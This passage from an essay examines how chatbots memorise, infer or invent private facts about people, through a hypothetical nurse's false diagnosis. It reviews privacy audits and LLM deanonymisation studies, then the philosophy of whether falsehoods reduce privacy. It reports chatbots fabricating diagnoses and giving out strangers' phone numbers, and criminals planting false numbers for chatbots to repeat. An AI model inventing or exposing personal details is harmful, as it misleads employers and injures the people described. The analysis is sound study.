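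Staufer and Morehouse tested this objection for sex, sexual orientation, eye colour and hair colour by checking whether GPT-4o did much worse on people with less common traits, as it would if it always gave the most common answer. Its accuracy stayed fairly high, for example on blue eyes. They call this analysis exploratory because some answers concerned only one participant. Some prompts also contained clues to the answer, a problem similar to the one Luo and colleagues found in extraction tests. For example, some prompts for a blue-eyed participant contained the letters "bl", and few eye colours start that way. The comparison with "this person" should remove part of this effect, but probably not all.

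Most of GPT-4o's success with ordinary people looks like inference from names and guesses at common values, rather than memory. It was right about 61% of the features that participants had seen or posted online and 32% of the rest. Memorisation could produce that gap, but so could the mix of easy and hard features, because people's sex is usually both online and easy to guess. Occupation is a better test. Participants reported that it was online in 25 of 30 cases, but GPT-4o got only 2 of the 30 right. It also got only 2 of 45 dates of birth right. None of its nine answers about medical conditions was right, and none of its four phone numbers was either.

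### What participants objected to

The 303 participants in the audit also judged whether each result felt like a privacy violation. They answered no for 87% of the results and yes for 4%, and they were unsure about 9%. Accuracy made little difference, since they regarded only 5% of the correct answers as violations. The most common reaction was neutral. Yet 72% of participants said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data generated about them. Some explained that they wanted control over their data, and one said that the generated data "might be riddled with errors".

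This doesn't show that people don't mind chatbots discussing their private lives, because the participants mostly chose harmless features, such as hair colour and native language, and fewer than 3% chose phone numbers. They also saw the results in private, whereas Dana's employer would see hers. In a separate survey of 155 EU residents, phone number, home address and medical condition caused the most concern.

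The survey asked people how concerned they would be if a model "knew or fabricated" each feature, so it can't show whether they would object more to a true diagnosis than to an invented one. The audit's closest evidence comes from the nine participants who tried the medical condition feature. GPT-4o got none of the nine right, but one participant still regarded the result as a privacy violation. At least one person may therefore have thought that a false medical claim could violate privacy, but nine people are far too few to show how common this view is.

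### Working it out from other information

The prompts in the audit contained little more than a name, but models can infer much more about people from their writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight attributes of each user. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex, and was 86.2% for location. In one example from the paper, a user complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 concluded that the user lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

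The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the comments and found almost no sign of it. However, they counted a model's answer as correct if it matched the labels they had assigned by reading the profiles, and they never asked the Reddit users themselves. The experiment therefore shows that models can draw much the same conclusions as a careful human reader, but a model that made the same mistake as that reader would still have been marked correct.

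Researchers can test whether an answer comes from inference by removing the clues and seeing whether the answer changes. Staab and colleagues used commercial software to delete places, names, dates and similar details from the comments. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, so the model had relied partly on the deleted details and partly on subtler ones, such as regional expressions. The same test would work for Dana if the chatbot could read her posts when it answered. Somebody could delete the posts about sleepless weeks and a change of medication, then ask again. If the posts were in the training data instead, only the developer could remove them, and would have to retrain the model.

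Later systems can search for clues themselves. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed directly identifying details from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, then had models with web access try to identify them. The models identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names they gave were right. Lermen and colleagues warn that these users were easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous. They had linked their accounts to their real identities, so they were probably less careful. Still, a pseudonym may no longer reliably hide who wrote a post about an illness.

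Comparing a model's answers with and without web search also helps show how much it invents when it lacks information about someone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, asked models to profile 30 consenting computer scientists from their names and affiliations. Without search, GPT-4o declined in 10% of cases. In the rest it made about four claims per person, none of them true of that person. With search, 71% of its claims were correct, and with search and step-by-step reasoning, 92% were. Search helped some other models much less. For example, fewer than 3% of DeepSeek V3's claims were correct even with search.

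Differences between the tasks help explain the gap between GPT-4o's 0% in this study and its 45% in the LMP2 audit. In the audit, participants mostly asked about features with few possible values, and the prompts contained clues. Chen and colleagues left the model to come up with its own facts about researchers it had apparently not memorised. Questions about someone's private life can be of either kind. "Does Dana have children?" is easy to guess correctly, but "What is Dana being treated for?" is much harder.

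### One answer, several sources

Suppose the chatbot's answer is longer: "Dana, a nurse in Leeds, took several months off in 2023 after doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder." The model may have memorised her job from a professional profile, inferred the city from the name of her hospital, and invented the diagnosis. If the employer confirms the job and city, the diagnosis will seem more credible, although it has a different origin.

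Even the diagnosis can have more than one source. If the training text mentions Dana's long absence from work, the names of illnesses become more probable. Her age and sex make some illnesses more likely than others, and the model may produce "bipolar disorder" simply because people often write about it. These influences combine into a single probability for the next word, and the model keeps no record of what contributed to it.

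There is no sharp line between inference and guessing. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that population statistics help make inferences about a person possible. If a system infers a diagnosis from Dana's posts about her medication, it relies mostly on information about her. If it uses only her age and sex, it relies almost entirely on information about other people, and the result is hard to tell apart from an invention.

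Staufer and colleagues conclude that tests based only on a model's output can show which claims it associates with a name but not where they came from. In their view, memorisation, inference, the combination of indirect clues and reliance on population averages all look the same from the outside. Web search makes the source harder to identify, because the answer to the same question can change with the search results. But it also lets users check whether a page linked in the answer contains the claim. If it does, the page is a likely source, but otherwise the claim may have come from anywhere.

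Asking the chatbot where it got a claim is not a good substitute. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) studied the claims that 12 models made about their own users and found that, on average, 41.6% went beyond what the evidence supported. Models that reported fewer unsupported claims of their own tended to have more according to an external judge (correlation −0.60), although with only 12 models the uncertainty is large enough to include no correlation at all. The internal signals of familiarity don't show where a claim came from either, because they concern the name rather than the claim.

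Dana is better placed than her employer to judge the model's claim, because she knows whether she is ill. But she doesn't know what was in the training data, and she may not realise how much her posts reveal. In *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), 240 Americans judged what a model could infer from short texts and did only a little better than chance. If Dana has never mentioned her illness online, she may well conclude that her clinic leaked her file, even if the model inferred the diagnosis from her posts or guessed it.

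The developer can investigate further by searching the training data, checking what the web search returned and running the model again with a different name. But finding Dana's record in the data would not prove that the answer came from it. A lucky guess such as case D is even harder to recognise, because Dana must confirm that the diagnosis is true and the developer must look for any record or clue that the model might have used.

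## Whether a falsehood can reduce someone's privacy

In case E, Dana's false diagnosis comes from a mix-up in her clinic's leaked patient list. Most philosophers who have written about this would say she has lost no privacy about her health, because the employer hasn't learned anything true about it.

Three claims are easy to confuse. A falsehood might harm Dana just as a disclosure would, for instance by losing her the job. It might reduce her privacy, which depends on what other people have found out about her. Or it might violate her right to privacy, which depends on how other people are allowed to treat her. Hardly anyone in the debate disputes the claim about harm. The other two are controversial, and some philosophers accept one without the other.

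### The argument that only truths count

The argument for factive privacy is short:

1. Someone loses privacy about a personal matter only if another person comes to know it.
2. Nobody can know something false.
3. So nobody loses privacy when another person comes to believe something false about them.

The link between privacy and knowledge is plausible. When someone reads a diary, the writer loses privacy because the reader finds things out. David Matheson, whose definition Blaauw quotes, holds that one person has privacy from another about a personal fact if and only if the other doesn't know it. The standard view in philosophy is also that nobody can know a falsehood, so even someone who is certain that the Earth is flat doesn't know it.

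However, several defenders of factive privacy no longer think that a loss requires knowledge. Blaauw imagines a compulsive liar who hears Bill's secret and, for once, repeats it truthfully to John. John can't know the secret from such an unreliable source, but Bill has less privacy than before. Blaauw therefore treats privacy as a matter of degree and counts weaker states, such as a true belief with some justification, but not lucky guesses. Don Fallis, in *Privacy and lack of knowledge* (2013), also denies that privacy is simply a lack of knowledge, and his alternative requires a suitable causal link between the fact and the belief. Carissa Véliz requires less than either. Her summary of her view in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book* says that true beliefs can be enough. On her view, Dana loses privacy in case D, where the chatbot's invention happens to be right.

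Nobody can know a falsehood, but people can have very good reasons to believe one, as a patient does when a reliable test gives the wrong result. If a well-founded belief is enough for a privacy loss, the truth requirement no longer follows from the nature of knowledge and needs its own defence. Skopek's *Untangling Privacy* lists truth as a separate element of a privacy loss, alongside access and epistemic merit (roughly, a good basis for the belief). Hernández's *The Epistemology of Privacy* (2025) also treats truth as a separate condition.

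Blaauw defends the requirement by comparing privacy with related concepts. In his view, people can't reveal a falsehood, keep it secret or keep it confidential, although they may think they are doing so. This is least convincing for confidentiality, since a doctor who promises to keep a file confidential has promised to protect all of it, including any mistakes. Parent (1983), in *A New Definition of Privacy for the Law*, builds truth into his definition by limiting personal information to facts that most people in a society choose not to reveal widely, or that a particular person is acutely sensitive about. He places false impressions under libel or slander. Hernández adds that falsehoods can protect privacy. Someone who fills her online profiles with made-up details leaves companies with a false picture of her, and it would be odd to say she loses privacy every time a company believes it.

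In some theories, truth enters through an assumption about evidence. Cofone and Robertson (2018), in *Privacy Harms*, measure privacy by how uncertain other people are. Someone who wants to find out how much Dana owes starts with a range of possible amounts, and each piece of evidence narrows it. Her privacy is the standard deviation of that person's beliefs, a measure of how widely they spread. Suppose the employer's beliefs form a bell curve around £20,000 with a standard deviation of £10,000. A document then arrives, and the employer expects its errors to follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation. Under the usual rule for combining the two, the new standard deviation is

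1/√(1/10,000² + 1/10,000²) ≈ £7,071.

Dana's privacy has fallen, but the amount stated in the document doesn't affect this calculation. If a clerk had put someone else's debts under her name and the employer didn't suspect it, the standard deviation would fall just as far. The model connects privacy to truth only through the assumption that evidence centres on the true value, which doesn't hold for a mixed-up file.

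### Three letters

In Blaauw's main example, John's mother has always told him that his father is a convicted murderer. She is misleading him, but John believes her and is too embarrassed to tell anyone. Blaauw argues that John only thinks he has privacy about the conviction, because there was no conviction to keep private.

Schneider (2025), in *Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods?*, continues the story. A visitor to John's home opens a letter in which his mother discusses the murder, and believes it. In a second version, the visitor also tells all their friends. On Blaauw's view, neither act reduces John's privacy. Schneider accepts that John might be relieved to learn that the story was false and no real secret had come out. But she finds it equally plausible that he would stay angry, because the visitor read his letter without permission and may have caused as much embarrassment as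 a true story would have. She assumes that both acts wrong John and asks what that wrong consists of.

John's case, like others about crime, is not an ideal test. Parent's definition excludes facts on the public record, so under it the visitor might not have reduced John's privacy even if the story had been true. Part of the offence is also opening someone else's letter, which would be wrong whatever the letter contained.

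Schneider also discusses an example from Kappel's *Epistemological Dimensions of Informational Privacy* (2013). An intruder with poor German breaks into a neighbour's house, reads a letter and concludes that the neighbour, Adam, belongs to a neo-Nazi party. In fact, the letter rejects Adam's application to join, which he made as part of undercover work to expose the party. This time the letter is accurate, but the intruder misunderstands it. Kappel thinks Adam has lost no privacy, but that the intruder has still violated his right to it.

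Schneider's third letter is the closest to Dana's situation. An employer opens a worker's letter from her healthcare provider and reads that she has tested positive for Covid. This is a clear privacy violation if the result is correct. But the employer does the same thing and forms the same belief if the result is a false positive, and perhaps nobody will ever discover the mistake. Similarly, if a hacker reads the diagnoses of 500 patients and 10 are wrong, the factive view implies that only the 490 patients with correct diagnoses have lost privacy about their illnesses.

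Rubel (2011), in *The Particularized Judgment Account of Privacy*, describes a mix-up almost identical to the one at Dana's clinic, in which a healthcare provider attaches one patient's history to another's name and then releases the record. Rubel supposes that the false record leaves out a condition the named patient wanted to hide, so she would rather people read this version than the correct one. She still objects to its release, which means her complaint can't be about harm or inaccuracy. But this doesn't prove that she has lost privacy, because she may be objecting to what the provider did rather than to anything readers found out.

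Rubel also argues that the factive view would force people to revise their judgments about the past. If doctors decided decades later that a condition had never existed, a patient whose diagnosis had leaked would have lost no privacy. This is a weaker objection, because people revise other judgments in the same way. A family that discovers its stolen painting was a fake concludes that it never lost a masterpiece, but still considers the person who took it a thief.

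### Defamation

If the visitor doesn't reduce John's privacy, defamation might explain what the visitor did wrong. Schneider objects that defamation involves telling somebody something, so it can't explain what is wrong with reading the letter and keeping quiet. Defamation also requires a claim that damages someone's reputation. In another of her examples, a proud mother posts her adult son's excellent exam results on Facebook, although she knows he doesn't want them public. If a computer error had produced the results, the post would be false and flattering, but he would have much the same complaint as if they were correct.

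She adds that a defamer has usually checked too little, while someone who invades another person's privacy has often investigated too much. Trying to confirm the story would help the visitor's defence against a charge of defamation, but searching further through John's letters to do so would make the intrusion worse.

These objections are persuasive about reading the letter. They are less decisive about spreading the story, because the visitor clearly spreads a damaging falsehood. But that falsehood accuses John's father of murder, so defamation most obviously explains a wrong to his father. It explains less well why John, who received the letter and kept its contents to himself, also has a complaint.

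### Violations without a loss

Another way to keep the factive view is to say that the visitor violates John's right to privacy without reducing his privacy. People can lose privacy without having their rights violated, but Kappel needs a case where someone's right to privacy is violated and they lose no privacy. Schneider cites Lauritz Munch and Jakob Mainz, who object that a right to privacy should protect privacy. If Adam's privacy is intact, Kappel must explain what the intruder violated.

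Véliz argues that people have a right to robust privacy, meaning that their privacy should be secure even if circumstances change. The idea comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that love is not really love if it would end when the beloved changed their name. Véliz thinks that someone who takes a friend's diary, in case they ever feel like reading it, violates the friend's right even before anyone reads it. Schneider extends this reasoning to falsehoods, which Véliz doesn't do, and argues that the visitor failed to respect John's robust privacy because they would have read his letter even if it had been true.

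Schneider objects that the robust view makes violations too common. Suppose your roommate would read your diary if you quarrelled, but you get along well and she leaves it alone. On the robust view, she is already violating your right to privacy. Schneider finds this implausible. A person who loves someone only conditionally may be failing to love them properly, but isn't violating anyone's right to be loved.

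Control accounts explain violations without access differently. They define privacy as control over information about oneself, so a person can lose it before anyone reads anything. Blaauw compares this to saying that a thief has already taken the jewels because someone left the safe open. For Schneider, the main difficulty is that control accounts lead to different conclusions about Adam and John. Adam loses privacy because the intruder took control of accurate information about him, despite misreading it. If the account also treats privacy as factive, John's letter causes no such loss, because it contained nothing true about his father for anyone to control.

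She uses two examples to argue that this line is arbitrary. In one, a woman disguises her letters by putting "it is not true that" before every sentence, so a thief who reads them believes the opposite of the truth. The thief has taken either true information in code or false information, and there seems to be no way to decide which. In the other, a German speaker who mixes English into her diary writes that she has bought a "gift" for her husband. *Gift* means poison in German, so a German reader concludes that she is planning a murder. Whether the diarist has lost privacy should not depend on whether the entry counts as a true sentence in a mix of German and English or a false one in German.

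### Falsehoods that draw out truths

A rumour can indirectly reduce someone's privacy. The legal scholar Ruth Gavison noted that defamatory falsehoods draw attention to a person, which may lead to a loss of privacy. Véliz adds that victims may feel they have to disclose something true in reply. In her example, a woman facing rumours about her sex life tells people that she is single and celibate. Defenders of the factive view can accept this, because the privacy lost concerns truths. Blaauw accepts it in his example of someone who falsely tells the public that another person is a heavy drinker. The lie indirectly reduces the victim's privacy if he replies that he has never touched alcohol, but if he says nothing, it damages his public identity and not his privacy.

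Schneider replies that the wrong doesn't depend on such a disclosure. John may never learn that the visitor read the letter. If he does, he can ignore the story or invent a better one, such as that his father works for the CIA. Even if he tells people that his father isn't a murderer, he reveals very little, because they would have assumed this anyway. People generally presume that their colleagues aren't seriously ill or depressed and that their colleagues' parents aren't criminals, though statistically some of these presumptions must be wrong.

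A convincing denial can require more disclosure than this last point implies. If Dana tells her employer she does not have bipolar disorder, the employer may ask why she was away from work for several months. She might then have to mention a miscarriage or a dying parent, which would be a real loss of privacy. But she would first have to learn what the chatbot had said, and rejected applicants rarely find out why. Pressure to disclose therefore explains how a falsehood can lead to a loss of privacy, but not why it would be wrong for the employer to read her medical file.

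### Propositional privacy

Le Morvan accepts that falsehoods can reduce privacy, but only one kind. He distinguishes being ignorant of a proposition from being ignorant that it is true. In an example that Schneider quotes, the proposition is that a woman carries genes that raise her risk of breast cancer. She has factive privacy from people who don't know that it is true, and propositional privacy only from people who are ignorant of the proposition itself. False propositions can reduce propositional privacy, so in case E Dana loses that kind and keeps her factive privacy.

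The difficulty is that propositional privacy is easily lost. According to Schneider, Le Morvan counts any attitude towards the proposition, including speculation, as reducing it. Wondering whether a colleague is depressed would therefore reduce the colleague's privacy. The employer would reduce Dana's privacy by typing "Does Dana have bipolar disorder?", even before the chatbot answered. Nobody has a right not to be wondered about, so a loss of propositional privacy doesn't explain why the visitor wronged John.

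Schneider acknowledges that Le Morvan only wants to describe privacy and leaves open what is moral or legal. The distinction may still matter in law. Le Morvan's *Information, Privacy, and False Light* (2018) argues that whether information can be false affects whether the American false light tort is coherent.

### Attempted violations

Trying to violate someone's privacy can be wrong even if the attempt fails. The visitor and the employer both tried to find out something private and failed only because of luck, which many people think shouldn't excuse wrongdoing. Calling these acts attempts lets the factive view explain why they are wrong, and why the wrong has more to do with privacy than with defamation, without accepting that anyone lost privacy or that a full violation took place.

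Schneider thinks this may satisfy people who are already sure that privacy is factive, but that the Covid letter shows its limits. It seems strange that the accuracy of the test should decide whether the employer violated the worker's privacy or only attempted to, especially if everyone, including the worker, goes on believing the result.

Defenders can add that the employer did learn that the worker took a test and that the letter reports a positive result. The visitor also learned what John's mother had written to him. In an example from the philosopher Anita Allen, someone secretly reads a writer's diary and forms only false beliefs from the fantasies in it. According to Hernández, Matheson similarly replies that the writer has lost privacy about his imagination and his writing, but not about the events he made up. Schneider agrees that these smaller losses are real but calls the solution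 a "band-aid", because the worker mainly worries about people thinking she has Covid.

One of Rubel's examples raises another problem for the view that only truths can reduce privacy. A girl confesses to an assault she did not commit. Her social worker tells one person that she committed it, which is false, and another that she confessed, which is true. On that view, she loses privacy about her criminality to the second person but not to the first, which Rubel finds implausible.

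Smaller truths are no more helpful in Dana's case. The worker's employer saw a letter from a healthcare provider, but Dana's employer sees only a sentence saying that she has bipolar disorder, and doesn't learn that a clinic has a file on her or what the file says. If falsehoods can't reduce privacy, then Dana loses almost no privacy when her employer reads the chatbot's answer in case E, even though the answer came from her medical record.

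### Warranted beliefs and authentic sources

Schneider prefers to weaken the truth requirement. In her view, a false belief can reduce someone's privacy if it is warranted or rational, or perhaps if it comes from an authentic source. The visitor had good reason to believe a letter from John's mother, and the employer had good reason to believe a test result. Someone who simply makes up a rumour has no such basis, so she would leave blatant fabrications to defamation. (The next section considers claims with no source at all.)

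Rubel's account has similar results. For Rubel, privacy consists of limits on the judgments others can reasonably make about a person. A judgment is reasonable if the evidence supports it, given reasonable background beliefs, even if some of those beliefs are false. In the nineteenth century, a stolen record describing a patient's "primitive" forehead could have reduced his privacy about his mental faculties, because medical science at the time treated skull shape as evidence of them. By contrast, hearing today that a doctor has diagnosed someone with "the vapors" would support no reasonable conclusion about the patient's health.

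Schneider defends her proposal by analogy with discrimination. If an employer rejects an applicant in the mistaken belief that he belongs to a religious minority, people count this as discrimination, not merely attempted discrimination. The mistake doesn't make the treatment less unfair, and she thinks the same should hold for privacy.

The analogy strongly supports the claim about harm. Its support for the claim about loss is less clear, because discrimination concerns how people treat someone, while a loss of privacy concerns what they have found out about her. An employer who rejects Dana because of a disorder she doesn't have may be discriminating against her, whether or not she has lost any privacy. Defenders of the factive view can therefore accept the analogy and say that the wrong it explains is discrimination.

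Hernández's example of fake online profiles is a more serious problem. A company may have good reason to believe a woman's fake profile, and the profile seems to be an authentic source because it is her own account of herself. Schneider's condition then appears to imply that the woman loses privacy by misleading the company, even though she misled it to protect herself. Schneider could perhaps reply that the profile is not authentic because the woman made it to deceive, but John's mother also wrote to deceive.

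Schneider's condition can also give different answers depending on whether it requires warrant or authenticity. Kappel's intruder relied on an authentic letter, but a belief based on poor German is hardly warranted. An employer who trusts a normally honest referee may have a warranted belief that doesn't come from any authentic record. For chatbots, warrant depends on how far a reasonable reader would trust the answer, while authenticity depends on where the answer came from. In case E the file is authentic in that it really is the clinic's, but the employer can't see it. If the condition requires warrant, Dana's loss depends partly on how reliable chatbots generally are on such questions.

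### What a concept of privacy is for

Intuitions about these cases conflict, and Schneider doesn't think more examples will settle the matter. She compares the disagreement to debates over whether "information" must be true. Some philosophers insist that it must, although people often talk about "false information" without contradicting themselves. False statements can even be more useful than true ones. If 200 guests are coming to a party, a caterer told to expect 201 will be better prepared than one correctly told to expect between 100 and 200.

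Schneider, following the philosopher Allan Hazlett, suggests that the two sides have different aims. Traditional epistemologists look for the necessary and sufficient conditions of a concept, and some of them hold that falsehoods, by definition, can't reduce privacy. Others ask what people need the concept for. Schneider thinks privacy should protect people from unwelcome intrusions. False beliefs can leave someone just as vulnerable as true ones, so for this purpose she prefers a concept that covers both.

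Parent also wants a useful concept of privacy, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. He objected to American courts extending the right to privacy to decisions about contraception and abortion, which he thought were matters of liberty. In his view, a narrow definition makes it easier to see which value is at stake, and other concepts can cover the rest. If the law on defamation, discrimination and breach of confidence already protects people like Dana, broadening "privacy" to include false beliefs may only make her complaint harder to identify.

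A more protective concept is also not always better. Schneider herself rejects Le Morvan's propositional privacy, which covers more than her own proposal, as too broad. Her case therefore depends on whether only a non-factive concept can explain some feature of an intrusion like the one on the Covid letter.

### A right against wrongful inquiry

The best reply on the factive side comes from Munch's *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*. Munch argues that people lose privacy only when others learn truths about them, but that the right to privacy is a right against certain kinds of inquiry, where inquiring means wanting the answer to a question and taking steps to find it. In one of Munch's examples, Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she ends up with only false beliefs about her. Linda has lost no privacy, but Shoshana has violated her right to it.

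This fills the gap in Kappel's position. Inquiry is how people normally come to know things, so a right against wrongful inquiry protects privacy even in cases where the inquiry fails. In the same way, a ban on drink-driving protects lives even though drivers can break it without hurting anyone. Munch's account also avoids the excesses of robust privacy, because the right protects against what people do, not what they would do in other circumstances. If Sophia buys an X-ray device to spy on Miranda but never uses it, she has only acquired the means to inquire and has not violated the right.

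Schneider's cases about reading then have a simple explanation. The visitor violated John's right by opening the letter, and the employer violated the worker's right by opening hers, whether or not the contents were true. The hacker violated the rights of all 500 patients equally. None of these verdicts depends on luck or on anyone losing privacy through a falsehood.

Spreading the story is harder to explain. Munch proposes that every act that violates the right to privacy can be described as an instance of inquiry, but the visitor isn't trying to find anything out by telling friends. The same problem arises with true secrets. A doctor who gossips about a patient's diagnosis learned it properly and isn't trying to learn anything more. Munch broadens the account to include careless acts that could form part of an inquiry, such as idly pointing an X-ray machine at a neighbour's wall, but gossip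 doesn't fit easily into that category either. Hernández, who defends Véliz's account against Munch, holds that spreading false rumours about someone violates their right to privacy even though they lose no privacy.

Munch's account can still explain much of what is wrong in case E. If the employer had no business asking about Dana's health, then asking was wrong, whether or not her entry was correct. Munch argues that the US National Security Agency may have violated people's rights by collecting huge amounts of phone and internet data, even though it mostly never looked at the data, because gathering evidence is already part of an inquiry. A developer that includes a leaked patient list in its training data might be doing something similar, but it isn't trying to answer any question about Dana, so it may be closer to the careless neighbour. The mistake in her file makes no difference to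 either comparison.

The two sides still disagree about people who receive a falsehood without looking for it. Suppose the employer asks only where Dana used to work, and the chatbot adds that she has bipolar disorder. If the diagnosis is correct, Dana has lost privacy. If it is wrong, the factive view implies that she has lost none, and any privacy complaint must concern how the list leaked and how the developer came to use it. On Schneider's proposal, she has lost privacy to the employer in both cases, provided the employer had good reason to believe the answer or a genuine record is enough.

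## Whether it matters that the claim was made up from nothing

In case E, the mistaken diagnosis at least came from a file about Dana, but in case C the chatbot had no information about her health. Schneider would leave blatant fabrications to defamation, because people can make them up without any searching and usually give others no reason to believe them.

Her objection combines two points, that nobody investigated Dana and that nobody has a good reason to believe the claim. When a person starts a rumour, usually both are true or neither is. But a chatbot that investigated nothing may still give the employer some reason to believe its answer.

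### Fabrication or testimony

John's mother made up the story about his father, but Schneider thinks the visitor had good reason to believe it. So the fact that somebody invented a claim doesn't settle whether a later reader can reasonably believe it. If the chatbot is like John's mother and the employer is like the visitor, Dana could lose privacy in case C too.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because a mother is well placed to know whether her child's father is a murderer, while a model with no information about Dana is not well placed to comment on her health, however confident its answer sounds. The mother's letters are therefore normally good evidence about the family. The model's accuracy on other subjects makes its answer about Dana only a little more credible, much as always being right about tax law does little to make a colleague a good source on the neighbours' illnesses.

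On the other hand, the employer can't tell which questions the model has information about. People reasonably accept much of what they're told without asking how the speaker found out, and a chatbot may state a person's diagnosis in the same tone it uses to name the capital of France. Whether the employer's belief is reasonable then depends on how often such answers are right, which depends heavily on what the model does when it has no information.

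Suppose employers ask a chatbot about 100,000 people, 1% of whom have bipolar disorder. The chatbot has accurate health records for a random 10% of these people and reports them correctly, which produces 100 true diagnoses. It has no records for the other 90,000. If it invents the disorder for 5% of them, it adds 4,500 diagnoses, about 45 of which are correct by chance. Only about 145 of the 4,600 diagnoses, or 3%, are true, and an employer who understood this would not believe any of them. Suppose better training then cuts the rate of invention to 0.05%. The chatbot now adds only 45 invented diagnoses to the 100 real ones, and about 69% of the diagnoses are true.

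Tying privacy to reasonable belief has an awkward consequence. If 69% is high enough for a belief to be reasonable, then on that theory the improved chatbot reduces the privacy of the roughly 45 people it falsely diagnoses, while the unreliable one reduced nobody's privacy, even though it falsely diagnosed about 4,455 people. Similarly, a counterfeit note deceives a careful shopkeeper only where most notes are real. But Dana could lose the job in either situation, because employers sometimes believe things without good reason.

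The employer also has more reason to believe an answer that cites a page about Dana than one that cites nothing, even if the page doesn't mention her health. But a link makes the claim easy to check, so an employer who never opens it has less excuse for believing it. Schneider's alternative condition, that the belief must come from an authentic source, avoids these complications. Under that condition, Dana loses no privacy in Case C, because the claim has no authentic source, whatever the answer appears to cite.

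### When the invention happens to be true

In case D, where the invented diagnosis is true, Dana loses privacy on Véliz's view. On Fallis's view she does not, because her illness played no part in producing the employer's belief.

The example of a stopped clock supports Fallis's view. Someone who looks at the clock at the right moment forms a true belief about the time, but hasn't learned the time from it. A chatbot that attributed bipolar disorder to every job applicant would be right for one in 100 of them, but it would be strange to say it had discovered their secrets.

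Dana is still worse off than in case C in a way that concerns privacy. If her employer asks about the diagnosis, she can honestly deny a false one, but if it is true she has to lie, admit it or refuse to answer, and a refusal may look like an admission. The employer may also start to notice things that meant nothing before, such as a box of tablets or a regular appointment, and from then on the belief is linked to the illness. Fallis seems right about the moment when the employer reads the answer, but an invented claim that happens to be true can quickly lead to a real discovery.

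### Strangers' phone numbers

Chatbots have given out real people's phone numbers as business numbers. Cuthbertson (2026), in *'AI gave me your number'*, describes someone who received calls for over a month from strangers looking for a lawyer, a product designer or a locksmith. The callers said they got the number from Google's AI. Pérez Colomé (2026) reports on a man whose number both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini gave out by mistake. Between August and October he received at least eight calls or messages, including complaints and questions from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies.

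These calls don't show whether the models invented the numbers. In the first case, the model seems to have used the number as a placeholder whenever it needed contact details. A spokesperson for ClearNym, a company that removes people's data from the internet, told Cuthbertson that such numbers come from data brokers whose records ended up in training data, but the company has a commercial interest in that explanation. Criminals also plant false customer service numbers in online reviews and comments so that chatbots will repeat them.

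Chance can plausibly explain why a model gave out a real phone number if the user asked for a business's number, but not if the user asked for a particular person's. Suppose a country has 100 million possible mobile numbers and half are in use. A number that a model makes up for a locksmith has an even chance of belonging to somebody, but one it makes up for Dana has only a one in 100 million chance of being hers. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), a journalist describes how ChatGPT produced a real but outdated address and phone number. An old record is a much better explanation for that result than chance.

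Strangers who keep calling someone in search of a locksmith interrupt that person's day, which is an intrusion into private life in the ordinary sense. The person hasn't necessarily lost privacy in the sense of other people learning about them, since the callers may not even know whose number they have. An invented number can cause this intrusion without anyone believing anything about its owner, whereas an invented diagnosis normally affects Dana only if somebody believes it or at least takes it seriously.

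### Whether anything may be inferred from public information

In case B, the model inferred Dana's illness from her public posts. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) argues that people who obtain information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one of his examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom infers that Smith's kidneys don't work properly, although Smith doesn't realise that dialysis implies this and doesn't want Tom to know. Mainz thinks Tom has done nothing wrong.

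Mainz extends this to machine learning. Jones tells his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, all about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, and the model calculates that an owner of that type of truck is very likely to vote Republican, which Jones wanted to keep private. Mainz borrows his reasoning from Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. If Tim obtained every piece of information legitimately, it is hard to say at which step he wronged Jones. Mainz adds that merely having a thought about someone doesn't seem to violate their rights.

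The philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson disagree. They imagine Annabel, an actress who publishes her DNA online to encourage genetic research. She doesn't realise that experts can tell from it that she has a rare disorder, which she wants to keep secret. Brian, a researcher, discovers the disorder and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think he violated her right to privacy, because she gave up that right only over what she meant to make public. They accept the same conclusion about Sherlock Holmes, who deduces her illness from stories she tells at a party and keeps it to himself.

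Mainz replies that this would make ordinary life very difficult. If Tim knew he couldn't help inferring Jones's politics, he would have to cover his ears whenever Jones talked about the truck. Mainz also argues that people can give up a right without intending to, since what they communicate can differ from what they mean. This is convincing about Tim and Holmes, who can't easily avoid drawing conclusions, but less so about a chatbot, because a developer can train it not to answer questions about people's health without asking anyone to control their thoughts.

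Munch raises a different challenge by claiming that learning something by statistical inference is no different for privacy from learning it with an X-ray device. Mainz doesn't offer a full answer, but he suggests that people find statistical inference less objectionable when whoever makes the inference was entitled to use the information behind it.

Even if Mainz is right, his principle doesn't fully excuse the chatbot in case B. The principle covers drawing a conclusion, but the chatbot also passes its conclusion on to an employer. The principle also applies only to conclusions drawn from legitimately obtained information, and Mainz concedes that companies may have obtained much of their personal data illegitimately.

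Mainz defends only correct inferences. He sets incorrect ones aside because he finds it strange to think that producing false beliefs about people could violate their right to privacy. His defense therefore does not cover a false invention about Dana, even if it counts as a very bad inference from information anyone may use, such as her age and sex and the fact that some people have bipolar disorder.

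Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, distinguish inferences that guarantee a true conclusion from those that don't. If Peter has a genetic disposition to heart disease and Carl is his identical twin, Carl must have it too. But even if owning a certain car has a correlation of 0.9 with voting Republican, an owner may still vote Democrat. Tim's computer concluded only that Jones was *very likely* to vote Republican, which could be a sound conclusion even if Jones were an exception. A chatbot that wrote that Dana's posts were consistent with a mood disorder might likewise be correct. When it writes that she has bipolar disorder, it drops the uncertainty, and the answer looks the same as one with no evidence behind it.

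### Deepfakes

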